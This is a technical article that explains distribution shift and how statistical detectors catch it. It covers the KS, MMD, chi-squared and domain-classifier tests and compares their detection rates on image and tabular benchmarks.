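# Which Kinds of Distribution Shift Learned Detectors Can and Cannot Catch

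## Distribution shift and how a test detects it

A machine learning model learns from one collection of data and is then used on another. Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distributions that generated the two collections. A shift detector compares a batch of new data with reference data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Such detectors matter because models tend to fail without an error message. A classifier that receives unfamiliar data still returns predictions, even when they are wrong.

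Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical clinic. In August its staff train a model on the previous year's chest X-rays to recognise pneumonia, which 0.1% of those patients had. For several months the model detects pneumonia in roughly 0.1% of new patients, but in January that share rises to 5% of the last week's patients. The model has not changed, so the distribution of X-rays must have. The staff cannot tell from the 5% figure whether the model is still accurate or how many patients are really ill. Because pneumonia was very rare in its training data, the model tends to classify ambiguous X-rays as healthy, so the true rate may well be higher.

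The X-rays used to build or validate the August model are the source data, also called reference data. The January X-rays, on which the model is used, are the target data. If x is an input, y its label, p the source distribution and q the target distribution, a shift means that q(x, y) ≠ p(x, y).

### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y). Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift each change one factor in one of these products and leave the other fixed.

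In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the relation from input to label stays the same: q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x). A hospital that starts to serve an older district will see different X-rays, yet any given X-ray is as likely as before to come from a patient with pneumonia. In an example from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), two platforms may attract different posts, while the same post probably expresses the same sentiment on both.

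In label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives seasonal flu as a clinical example. The January clinic is another example if infected lungs look the same as they did in August and are just more common. Other papers call this prior shift or, in medicine, prevalence shift.

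Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, so that q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). In the strict form, which Dolin and colleagues use, the input distribution stays the same, so q(x) = p(x). *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes health centres that grade the same scan by different rules.

Selection bias arises when an example's chance of entering the data depends on its features or class. If S = 1 marks a collected example, the source data follow P(x, y | S = 1), while the target data follow the population's P(x, y). For example, doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions misrepresents pigmented lesions in general. Castro and colleagues show that if selection depends only on the image, P(y | x) stays the same, as in covariate shift. Selection that depends only on the diagnosis amounts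 to label shift. If selection depends on both, the sample can contain an association between image and diagnosis that the population lacks. Selection can also affect the target data, when only some of the new cases reach the model.

Label shift is easy to mistake for covariate shift because it usually changes the distribution of inputs too. Unlike covariate shift, it also changes how likely each label is for a given input. Suppose a certain shadow is 50 times as likely to appear on an X-ray if the patient has pneumonia. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about a 5% chance of having it. If 5% of patients have it, the chance is about 72%.

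Label shift also affects the inputs, so a test that looks only at x can often catch it. Strict concept shift leaves the input distribution unchanged. Lipton and colleagues point out that the predictions of any fixed model then also have the same distribution in source and target data. No test on inputs or predictions can therefore detect strict concept shift, however many examples it receives. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the online retailer Trendyol, uses some data streams whose input distribution never changes. Its tests can respond to those streams only because the data they compare include a label column.

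A real shift may not fit a single definition. A hidden variable that influences both input and label breaks the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift. In January, the clinic may well have sicker patients, older patients and a borrowed scanner all at once.

### Why detectors usually do without labels

The most direct way to check a deployed model is to compare its accuracy before and after deployment, but this requires true labels for the target data, which are scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 15 of which listed missing labels as an obstacle. Labels can arrive late or never, and sometimes acting on a prediction prevents anyone from learning the true label. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether it was fraud.

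How long true labels take to arrive depends on the field. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), labels for card fraud arrive within several days, those for insurance claims take months to years, and those for clinical outcomes may take years. Paying experts to label a sample shortens the wait, but *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) notes that hospitals often cannot afford to do this continuously.

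*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how delayed labels affect a monitor's alarm. The monitor raised an alarm when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell by more than 5% from its baseline. With instant labels, the alarm came shortly after the decline began, and with labels a week late, it came several steps later. With labels a month late, it did not come within the simulation's 20 steps. That is in large part because the window was short and a month's delay used up 18 of those steps, but the model would still have run unchecked for that month.

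Most detectors therefore compare unlabelled inputs, or quantities that a model computes from them. An alarm from such a detector shows that the data differ, but not whether the model has become worse.

### How a two-sample test reaches a decision

A two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It starts from the null hypothesis that they do, written q(x) = p(x). The test summarizes the difference between the samples as one number, the test statistic. Even samples from the same distribution differ a little, so the test judges the statistic by its p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

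In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) computed p-values for chest X-rays by reshuffling the images. They first calculated the statistic on 200 source images and 200 target images. Then they pooled the 400 images, split them at random into two groups of 200 and recalculated the statistic. They did this 999 times. Each random split mixes source and target images, so the 999 values show how the statistic varies by chance alone. If b of them equal or exceed the original value, the p-value is (1 + b) / 1,000, so b = 12 gives 0.013. Other tests use a known formula for the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis instead of reshuffling.

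The user sets a significance level in advance, usually 0.05, and the detector raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. In the example, b = 12 leads to an alarm and b = 80 does not. For a well-calibrated test, the significance level is also the false alarm rate, the share of unshifted cases that trigger an alarm. Lipton and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and found that without shift their test's p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% fall below 0.05. A clinic that tests every week at that level should expect two or three false alarms a year.

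The detection rate is the share of shifted cases in which the detector raises an alarm. Statisticians call it power, and papers on shift detection also call it "accuracy" or "true positive rate". Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a missed shift a Type II error. The user can set the false alarm rate, but the detection rate depends mainly on the size of the shift and the number of examples tested. A high p-value is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the batch may be too small to reveal a shift.

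*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018; presented at NeurIPS 2019) measured both effects on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The detection rates below, at a significance level of 0.05, are for its best detector, which compares the class probabilities that a classifier assigns to source and target images. Small shifts include faint noise and the removal of part of one class, and large shifts include heavy noise and strong rotations.

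| Shift | 10 target images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Large | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10% of examples affected | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 50% affected | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 100% affected | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The upper three rows group the shifts by strength, and the lower three group them by perturbed fraction, the share of the affected examples that the simulated shift alters or removes. Rabanser and colleagues describe rates above 0.5 as better than chance. That is a strict standard, since at this significance level a detector that raised alarms at random would do so in only 5% of cases.

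A shift that affects only a small fraction of the examples takes many more examples to detect. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, model a shifted distribution as a mixture q = (1 − δ) p + δ v, where a share δ of the target examples comes from an altered distribution v and the rest from p. Then q − p = δ (v − p), so when δ falls from 1 to 0.1, the difference that the test must find shrinks to a tenth. The random difference between two samples shrinks only with the square root of their size, so detecting a difference a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many examples. The results in the table fit this rough argument closely. The detection rate was 0.64 with 100 images, all affected, and 0.66 with 10,000 images, a tenth of them affected.

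Chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system show the same dependence on sample size. Kore and colleagues raised the share of male patients in sets of these images. With 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. A large radiology provider may collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months, so it would detect a shift late. The size of the increase alone also did not determine whether the test raised an alarm. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough, while patients over 65 required a 30% increase, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

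### Batches and single examples

A two-sample test evaluates a whole batch, while outlier detection, also called out-of-distribution detection in machine learning, evaluates one example at a time. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames it as a hypothesis test on a sample of one, where the null hypothesis is that the example x comes from p. In practice, a function scores how familiar each example looks, and the system rejects examples that score below a threshold.

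Batch tests and outlier detectors each miss things that the other catches. Every X-ray from the January clinic may look ordinary on its own, because the August data also contained a few infected lungs. Only the proportion of infected lungs has changed, and detecting that takes a batch. One corrupted scan among a thousand good ones hardly changes a batch statistic, but an outlier detector may reject it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection when only about 10% of the target examples are anomalous.

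Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested detectors on single aerial photographs and on windows of several. A classifier trained on one collection fell from 98% to 84% accuracy on another. Six methods for single images separated the two collections only moderately. Given a random image from each, their scores ranked the new one as more unusual 71% to 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At a threshold that gave a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was between 83% and 88%. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally did better as the window grew. The Cramér–von Mises test already had a high detection rate at 16 images, while a detector based on the Hellinger distance needed more. The detection rate counts alarms on shifted windows only, so a detector that raises alarms too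 readily would also score well on it.

A score that detects shift poorly on a single image can still work in a batch test, because a small but consistent difference in scores becomes detectable over many images. Dadalto and colleagues build batch detectors by scoring every example in a source window and a target window, then running a two-sample test on the two sets of scores.

### Why the benchmarks make their own shifts

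To measure a detection rate, an experimenter must know which batches have shifted, and this is seldom known for natural data. Researchers had long treated the official training and test images of MNIST as random draws from one source, until tests by Rabanser and colleagues detected that the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The benchmarks therefore split the data at random, so that both halves come from the same distribution, and then alter the target half by a known amount. Experimenters can then count false alarms on the unaltered split and misses on the altered one.

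This control makes the shifts somewhat less realistic. Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, but they call their set a stress test and do not claim that each alteration reproduces something that happens in a hospital. Natural shifts are realistic but uncontrolled. The two aerial collections differ in geography and in how they were photographed, so nobody can tell which difference the test detected.

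Benchmarks on image and tabular data repeatedly use five artificial shifts. Random noise and adversarial perturbation (small changes calculated to mislead a model) alter the inputs but not the labels. Class knock-out removes examples of one class, which produces label shift. Re-balancing also changes the class proportions. Subsampling imitates selection bias by keeping or dropping examples according to their features or class.

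## How the detectors work

The batch detectors in the benchmarks first reduce each example to a representation, usually a short list of numbers, and then run a two-sample test on the source and target representations. Rabanser and colleagues combined eight representations with four tests on images. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, applied the same scheme to 21 tabular datasets but left out the autoencoders and the kernel test.

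The reduction comes first because images have many variables. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test handles one variable at a time, so on raw images it has to run hundreds or thousands of times. Tests that handle many variables at once lose power as the number of variables grows.

Data used to fit a representation should not also serve as the reference. A classifier, for example, tends to be more confident about its training images than about new ones, so a detector that compared the classifier's outputs on training and target images could raise alarms without any shift. Rabanser and colleagues therefore fitted each representation on training images, then compared the target images with a separate validation set from the source. The table lists the representations as they used them on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

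| Representation | Numbers per image | What needs training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 784 or 3,072 | Nothing | KS or MMD |
| Principal components | 32 | A projection, on source data | KS or MMD |
| Sparse random projection | 32 | Nothing | KS or MMD |
| Untrained autoencoder | 32 | Nothing | KS or MMD |
| Trained autoencoder | 32 | Encoder and decoder, on source data | KS or MMD |
| Class probabilities | 10 | Nothing beyond the deployed model | KS or MMD |
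| Predicted class | 1 | Nothing beyond the deployed model | Chi-squared |
| Domain classifier's verdict | 1 | A new classifier for each target batch | Binomial |

### Representations computed from the inputs

Raw features lose no information, and a table with a dozen columns may need no dimensionality reduction. The drawback with images is the large number of variables.

Principal components analysis finds the directions in which the source data vary most. The first component is the weighted sum of pixels that has the largest variance. Each later component has the largest variance among the weighted sums uncorrelated with the earlier components. If the matrix X holds one image per row and R holds one direction per column, the reduced data are XR. On CIFAR-10, 32 components keep roughly 80% of the variance.

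The shift may be in the lost 20%, because the method ranks directions by how much the source images vary along them. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every source image, and a new scanner leaves a grey mark there. A pixel that never varies gets a weight of zero in every component, so the mark disappears from the representation.

Sparse random projection also computes 32 weighted sums of pixels, but it draws the weights at random, which is faster. For D input variables and K outputs, each weight is +√(v/K) or −√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v) each, and zero otherwise, where v = √D. (*Failing Loudly* gives v = 1/√D, a misprint that would make the probabilities exceed one.) For MNIST, v is 28, so each sum includes about 28 of the 784 pixels. Each pixel has a (27/28)³², or about 31%, chance of being left out of all 32 sums, and the test cannot detect a change confined to the pixels left out.

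An autoencoder consists of an encoder φ, a neural network that compresses an image to a few numbers (here 32), and a decoder ψ, a second network that is trained to rebuild the image from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖² over the source images, and the detector then uses only the encoder's outputs. These outputs retain information that helps rebuild source images, but nothing in training teaches the encoder to represent an artefact that no source image contains.

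The untrained version uses an encoder with random weights. Like a random projection, it needs no training data, but it is non-linear, and its convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels. The random weights and the network's structure determine what information it discards, regardless of the source data.

### Representations taken from the deployed model

A soft prediction test compares a classifier's class probabilities on source and target data. In a ten-class problem, the classifier reduces each image to ten probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues used a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on the source images. In practice, the test can use the classifier already in use, so the detector needs no extra training.

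This representation misses any change that leaves the probabilities the same. If brightness doesn't affect the model's probabilities, a brighter scanner will not trigger an alarm, and perhaps it should not. But the model may also assign patients with a new disease the same probabilities as healthy patients, and it would then fail on all of them without any change in its outputs.

The hard prediction test keeps only the most probable class. If the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.95 to 0.60 for every infected patient, the model still predicts pneumonia for each of them, so the predicted classes do not change.

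Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift the predicted classes are nevertheless enough. Let ŷ be the predicted class. If the inputs within each class stay the same, so do the model's error rates on each class, and

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y).

Suppose a model flags 90% of ill patients and 2% of healthy ones. If a share s of patients is ill, the model flags a share 0.9s + 0.02(1 − s) = 0.02 + 0.88s, so any change in s changes that share. With more classes, the proportions of predicted classes change if and only if the true class proportions change, provided that the source data contain every class that occurs in the target data and the confusion matrix is invertible. The confusion matrix records how often the model predicts each class for each true class.

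The model doesn't have to be accurate, but a less accurate one makes the shift harder to detect. If a model flags 50% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, the flagged share is 0.2 + 0.3s, where s is the share of patients who are ill. An outbreak then changes the flagged share only about a third as much as it would with an accurate model. Detecting the change takes roughly nine times as many examples, and more once the larger random variation of the flagged share is counted. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt prove that for some label shifts the p-value rises as the model's predictive power falls. In an MNIST experiment by Lipton and colleagues, a classifier trained for one pass over the data gave a much lower detection rate than one trained for five.

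If the model never ranks a rare class first, the hard predictions do not reflect that class, and the confusion matrix is not invertible. Lipton and colleagues suggest using class probabilities in this case, since a rare class's probability can rise without becoming the largest.

### What a reduction hides

Let φ be any representation fixed before the target data arrive. If a shift only moves probability between inputs to which φ assigns the same value, φ(x) has the same distribution in source and target, so the test compares two samples from one distribution. Its detection rate equals its false alarm rate, usually set to 5%, regardless of batch size.

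A representation can also hide part of a shift. Within each distribution, any set B of values that φ can produce has the same probability as the set of inputs that φ maps into B. So reducing the data cannot create a difference in probability between source and target, though it can shrink one.

Reducing the data's dimension can still raise the detection rate, because a test on fewer variables needs less evidence from each. This gain outweighs the lost information if the representation keeps most of the shift and drops most of the irrelevant variation. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can easily construct shifts that their representations hide. They speculate that such shifts are extremely rare unless someone designs them, and they do not offer the method as a defence against an attacker.

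### The KS test and the Bonferroni correction

The KS test compares two samples of a single variable. Let F_p(z) be the share of source examples whose value is at most z, and F_q(z) the same share for the target. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

Z = sup_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|.

Suppose 70% of source X-rays receive a pneumonia probability of at most 0.2, but only 63% of target X-rays do. The gap at 0.2 is then 0.07, and Z is at least that large. For n source and m target examples and a significance level α, the test raises an alarm when Z exceeds approximately

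√(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm)).

With 1,000 examples on each side and α = 0.05, the threshold is 1.358 × 0.0447 ≈ 0.061, so a gap of 0.07 triggers an alarm.

A representation with K variables needs K tests, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, and 784 almost always would. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the detector raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. The table gives the gap needed in at least one variable to raise an alarm.

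| Variables tested | Level for each test | Gap needed, 100 + 100 examples | 1,000 + 1,000 | 10,000 + 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.192 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| 10 (class probabilities) | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.077 | 0.024 |
| 32 (reduced images) | 0.0016 | 0.267 | 0.085 | 0.027 |
| 784 (MNIST pixels) | 0.00006 | 0.322 | 0.102 | 0.032 |

Correcting for 784 variables instead of one raises the required gap by a factor of only 1.7, which about 2.8 times as many examples would offset. A shift spread thinly over all the pixels is a larger risk. If every pixel has a gap of 0.05, none reaches the 0.102 required with 1,000 examples on each side, so the detector usually misses the shift even though the images as a whole may differ clearly.

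The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when the variables depend on one another. In a two-class problem the probabilities are p and 1 − p, so the two KS tests always give the same result. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt point out that the correction still halves the significance level, which halves the false alarm rate and lowers the detection rate. They instead fit the threshold to each dataset.

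Testing variables one at a time also misses any change in how they relate to each other. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, drew 300 examples of five independent normal variables, then 300 more in which the last two variables had a correlation of 0.8. Each variable has the same distribution in both samples, so KS tests on each variable cannot detect the difference. Their test, a kind of domain classifier, detected it with a p-value of 0.0099.

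The KS test can detect such a change after a reduction that mixes variables. The sum of the last two variables has a variance of 2 in the first sample and 3.6 in the second. Random projections and autoencoders compute many such sums, but they may not combine the right variables.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all variables at once. It uses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two examples are. Rabanser and colleagues used k(x, x̃) = exp(−‖x − x̃‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 for distant ones. They set the scale σ to the median distance between examples in the pooled sample.

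For two source examples x and x′ and two target examples y and y′, all drawn independently, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

If source and target have the same distribution, a source example resembles a target example as much as it resembles another source example, and the three terms cancel. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 within the source, 0.42 within the target and 0.39 between them. MMD² is then 0.40 + 0.42 − 0.78 = 0.04. The estimate from m source and n target examples replaces each expectation with an average over pairs, leaving out the pairing of an example with itself:

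MMD² ≈ 1/(m(m − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − 2/(mn) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).

This estimate has no bias, so it can fall slightly below zero when the distributions are equal.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the MMD in another way. They take a class of smooth functions, find the one whose average differs most between the two distributions, and use that difference. The kernel determines the class of functions, and therefore which shifts the test can find. With a Gaussian kernel like the one above, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails.

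The detector computes its p-value with a permutation test, the reshuffling procedure described earlier for chest X-rays. It needs to compute the kernel values only once, because reshuffling changes which sample an example belongs to but not its similarity to the other examples.

Exact MMD is slow on large samples because its computing time grows with the square of the number of examples. The full kernel matrix has 2,000² = 4 million values with 1,000 examples on each side, and 400 million with 10,000 on each side. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD on at most 1,000 target images.

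Gretton and colleagues propose an estimate whose computing time grows only in proportion to the sample size. It gives less information per example, but when data are plentiful it can reach a given miss rate with less computation. Pullu and colleagues use another approximation, random Fourier features, which converts each row into several hundred random features chosen so that their products approximate the kernel. The statistic is then the squared distance between the average source features and the average target features. Each row needs processing only once, so they could run this test on complete blocks of Trendyol's 137.5 million rows, whereas they ran exact MMD on samples of 3,000.

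Hediger and colleagues found that their test, which uses a random forest classifier, tends to do very well when individual variables change, even if only a few of them do. They judge that kernel tests such as MMD may be preferable when only the dependence between variables changes.

### The chi-squared test on predicted classes

A predicted class is a category without a natural order, so the KS test does not suit it. The hard prediction test instead counts how often the model predicts each class in the source and in the target. These counts form a table with two rows and C columns, one for each class. If O_ij is the count in a cell, the expected count E_ij is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. The statistic is

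X² = Σ_i Σ_j (O_ij − E_ij)² / E_ij.

Without a shift, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, the alarm threshold is 3.84 for two classes and 16.92 for ten.

Suppose the clinic from the first section compares 1,000 X-rays from August with 1,000 from January. The model predicts pneumonia once in August and 50 times in January, against an expected count of 25.5 in each month. The two pneumonia cells together contribute 2 × 24.5²/25.5 ≈ 47.1, and the two healthy cells add 1.2. The total of 48.3 is far above 3.84.

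A KS test on the pneumonia probabilities would probably miss the same outbreak. Suppose the true share of infected patients rose from 0.1% to 5% and nothing else changed. Only 4.9% of the probability has moved, so the gap between the two underlying cumulative distributions is at most 0.049, but the test detects a shift only when the observed gap exceeds about 0.061. The KS test applies one threshold along the whole scale, and that threshold has to allow for the large random variation in the middle. The count of a rare prediction varies much less by chance, and the chi-squared test accounts for this.

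This advantage applies only to rare classes that the model recognises well. The soft prediction test did better than the hard one over the full range of shifts in the image benchmark.

### The domain classifier and the binomial test

A domain classifier learns to tell source examples from target examples. If the two distributions are equal, no classifier can do this better than chance on new examples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure for two samples of equal size:

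1. Mark every source example 0 and every target example 1.
2. Shuffle the examples and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the marks.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Calculate how likely such an accuracy would be by chance, and raise an alarm if the probability is below the significance level.

Without a shift, each held-out prediction is correct with probability ½. The number of correct predictions out of n then follows a binomial distribution, and the accuracy is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). Training on half of 1,000 source and 1,000 target examples leaves 1,000 for the test, so the standard deviation of the accuracy is 1.58 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues test for deviations in both directions, so an accuracy above 50% must reach about 53.1%, or 1.96 standard deviations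 above chance, to be significant at the 5% level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab test only for accuracies above chance, so their threshold is about 52.6%.

They also derive the detection rate. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the rate is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − ½Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true accuracy of 55% at the 5% level, it is 94% with 1,000 held-out examples and only 26% with 100. When the samples differ strongly, a few hundred examples can be enough. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested whether papers from a machine learning conference came from different subject categories. With between 138 and 394 test examples, a small neural network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of categories.

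A domain classifier learns from the target data which features to use, whereas the other representations are fixed in advance. In principle the classifier can respond to any change in the inputs, but which changes it misses depends on its type and the amount of training data.

This flexibility requires more data, because the half of the examples used for training can't be used for the test. If all 2,000 could be used for the test, an accuracy of 52.2% would be enough to detect a shift. Keeping more examples for the test leaves fewer for training, which usually lowers the accuracy. A flexible classifier can learn subtler differences than a simple one but needs more training data. The detector also has to train a new classifier for every batch, since the old one learned to recognise the old target data. A deployed model needs neither the split nor the retraining. Lipton and colleagues note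 that if its training data came from elsewhere, all the new data can be used for the test.

Accuracy is also a coarse statistic. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) attributes the low power of accuracy-based tests to the limited set of values accuracy can take. For instance, with ten held-out examples, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects only if at least nine predictions are correct or at least nine are wrong. This happens by chance 2.1% of the time, so the test is stricter than its 5% level.

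Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, use the classifier's estimated probabilities instead of its predicted labels. An example that the classifier assigns to the target with 99% confidence is stronger evidence than one it assigns with 51%, but accuracy counts them equally. Their statistic approximates the ratio of the two distributions' likelihoods, and they argue that the statistic loses no information when there is enough data.

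Hediger and colleagues avoid the split with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the examples. Every example can therefore be classified by trees that did not train on it, so all the data can be used for both training and testing. Because these predictions depend on one another, the binomial formula no longer applies, and the test uses random permutations instead. In their simulations, this test had substantially more power than one with a held-out sample.

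### The best accuracy a domain classifier can reach

Even a perfect domain classifier cannot exceed an accuracy that depends on how far apart the two distributions are. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels as target, and let P(A) and Q(A) be its probabilities under the source and target distributions. With equal numbers of source and target examples, the accuracy is

½Q(A) + ½(1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½(Q(A) − P(A)).

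The largest value that Q(A) − P(A) can take, over all possible sets A, is the total variation distance between the distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The set that attains it contains every input with q(x) > p(x), so the best classifier labels exactly those inputs as target. Therefore

best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

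In *Mimic and Classify*, Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018) state the same result as a minimum error of ½ − ½ TV(P, Q) and call it folklore.

This ceiling is low when a shift affects few examples. If a shift alters a share δ of the target examples, the total variation distance is at most δ. However obvious the alteration, accuracy cannot exceed 55% when 10% of images are altered, or 52.5% when 5% are. The two-sided test requires 53.1% with 1,000 examples on each side, so it would usually miss a shift that alters 5% of images.

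A classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions. Accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) builds on this relation to estimate the minimum distance between two distributions. This estimate is more informative than a p-value, which depends on the sample size as well as the distance.

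At the January clinic, the share of infected patients rises by 4.9 percentage points, so the total variation distance is at most 0.049 and the best possible accuracy is at most 52.45%. Label shift usually changes the inputs, although Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt assume otherwise when they describe the domain classifier as unsuited to detecting it. The problems at the clinic are the low limit on accuracy and a binomial test that treats every verdict as a coin toss.

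A different calculation from the same verdicts would detect the outbreak. Hediger and colleagues measure the error rate separately on source and target examples and average the two. Without a shift the average is ½ for any classifier, and its standard error is

½ √( L₀(1 − L₀)/n₀ + L₁(1 − L₁)/n₁ ),

where L₀ and L₁ are the error rates on n₀ source and n₁ target examples. The best classifier for the clinic labels an X-ray as target only if it shows pneumonia. It is wrong on 0.1% of the source images and 95% of the target images, an average error of 47.55%. With 500 held-out images from each month, the standard error is 0.49 percentage points, so this result is about five standard errors below 50%. The binomial test assumes a standard deviation of 1.58 points and finds nothing unusual. The example assumes an ideal classifier, however, and a real one would have to learn what pneumonia looks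 like from about 25 infected patients.

Averaging the two error rates also helps when the samples differ in size. With 10,000 source and 1,000 target examples, a classifier that always answers "source" is right 91% of the time even when there is no shift. The most accurate classifier answers "target" only where q(x) is more than ten times p(x). If no input reaches that ratio, it always answers "source", whether or not there is a shift. Hediger and colleagues prove that with unequal sample sizes a test based on this classifier can miss a shift even with unlimited data. Lowering the cutoff so that the classifier answers "target" wherever q(x) > p(x) solves the problem.

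## The benchmark experiments and how the detectors rank overall

Two benchmarks have compared the main detectors on a wide range of artificial shifts, and their rankings are nearly opposite. On images, a test on the deployed model's class probabilities ranked first. On tabular data, the best detector was a test on the raw columns, well ahead of the test on class probabilities.

### The image benchmark of 2019

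Rabanser and colleagues used two ten-class datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained on 50,000 images from MNIST and 40,000 from CIFAR-10. They randomly split the remaining 20,000 images of each dataset into a validation half, which served as source data, and a test half, to which they applied a shift. The deployed model and the domain classifier were both ResNet-18 networks, and the other reductions, except the raw pixels, had 32 dimensions. They repeated the random split five times with the same training images, so the variation across repetitions reflects the choice of test images but not differences in training.

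The benchmark has ten shifts:

- Gaussian noise at three strengths
- a mixture of rotation, translation and zoom at three strengths
- adversarial perturbation
- the removal of images of class 0
- a medium image transformation combined with the removal of images of class 0
- a target set that contains only class 0, combined with a medium image transformation

Each shift had a perturbed fraction of 10%, 50% or 100%. The detectors received between 10 and 10,000 target images, except MMD, which received at most 1,000.

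Each combination of shift and sample size has 30 comparisons, from two datasets, three perturbed fractions and five splits. A detection rate of 0.03 for a single shift means one detection, and 0.07 means two. With no shift, a test at the 5% level would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 comparisons, so rates this low show no ability to detect the shift. A rate of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.09. Each overall rate below is based on 300 comparisons, so its standard error is about 0.03, though this figure is rough because the comparisons share images and trained models.

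| Representation and test | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | MMD instead, 100 | MMD instead, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Trained autoencoder, KS | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Sparse random projection, KS | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Principal components, KS | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
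| Raw pixels, KS | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Domain classifier, binomial | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Predicted class, chi-squared | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 | – | – |

The soft prediction test, in the first row, has the highest rate at every size from 20 images up, which Rabanser and colleagues present as their main result. Its lead at 1,000 images is large compared with the standard error. The differences among the five KS tests below it, which score between 0.54 and 0.56, are too small to be meaningful.

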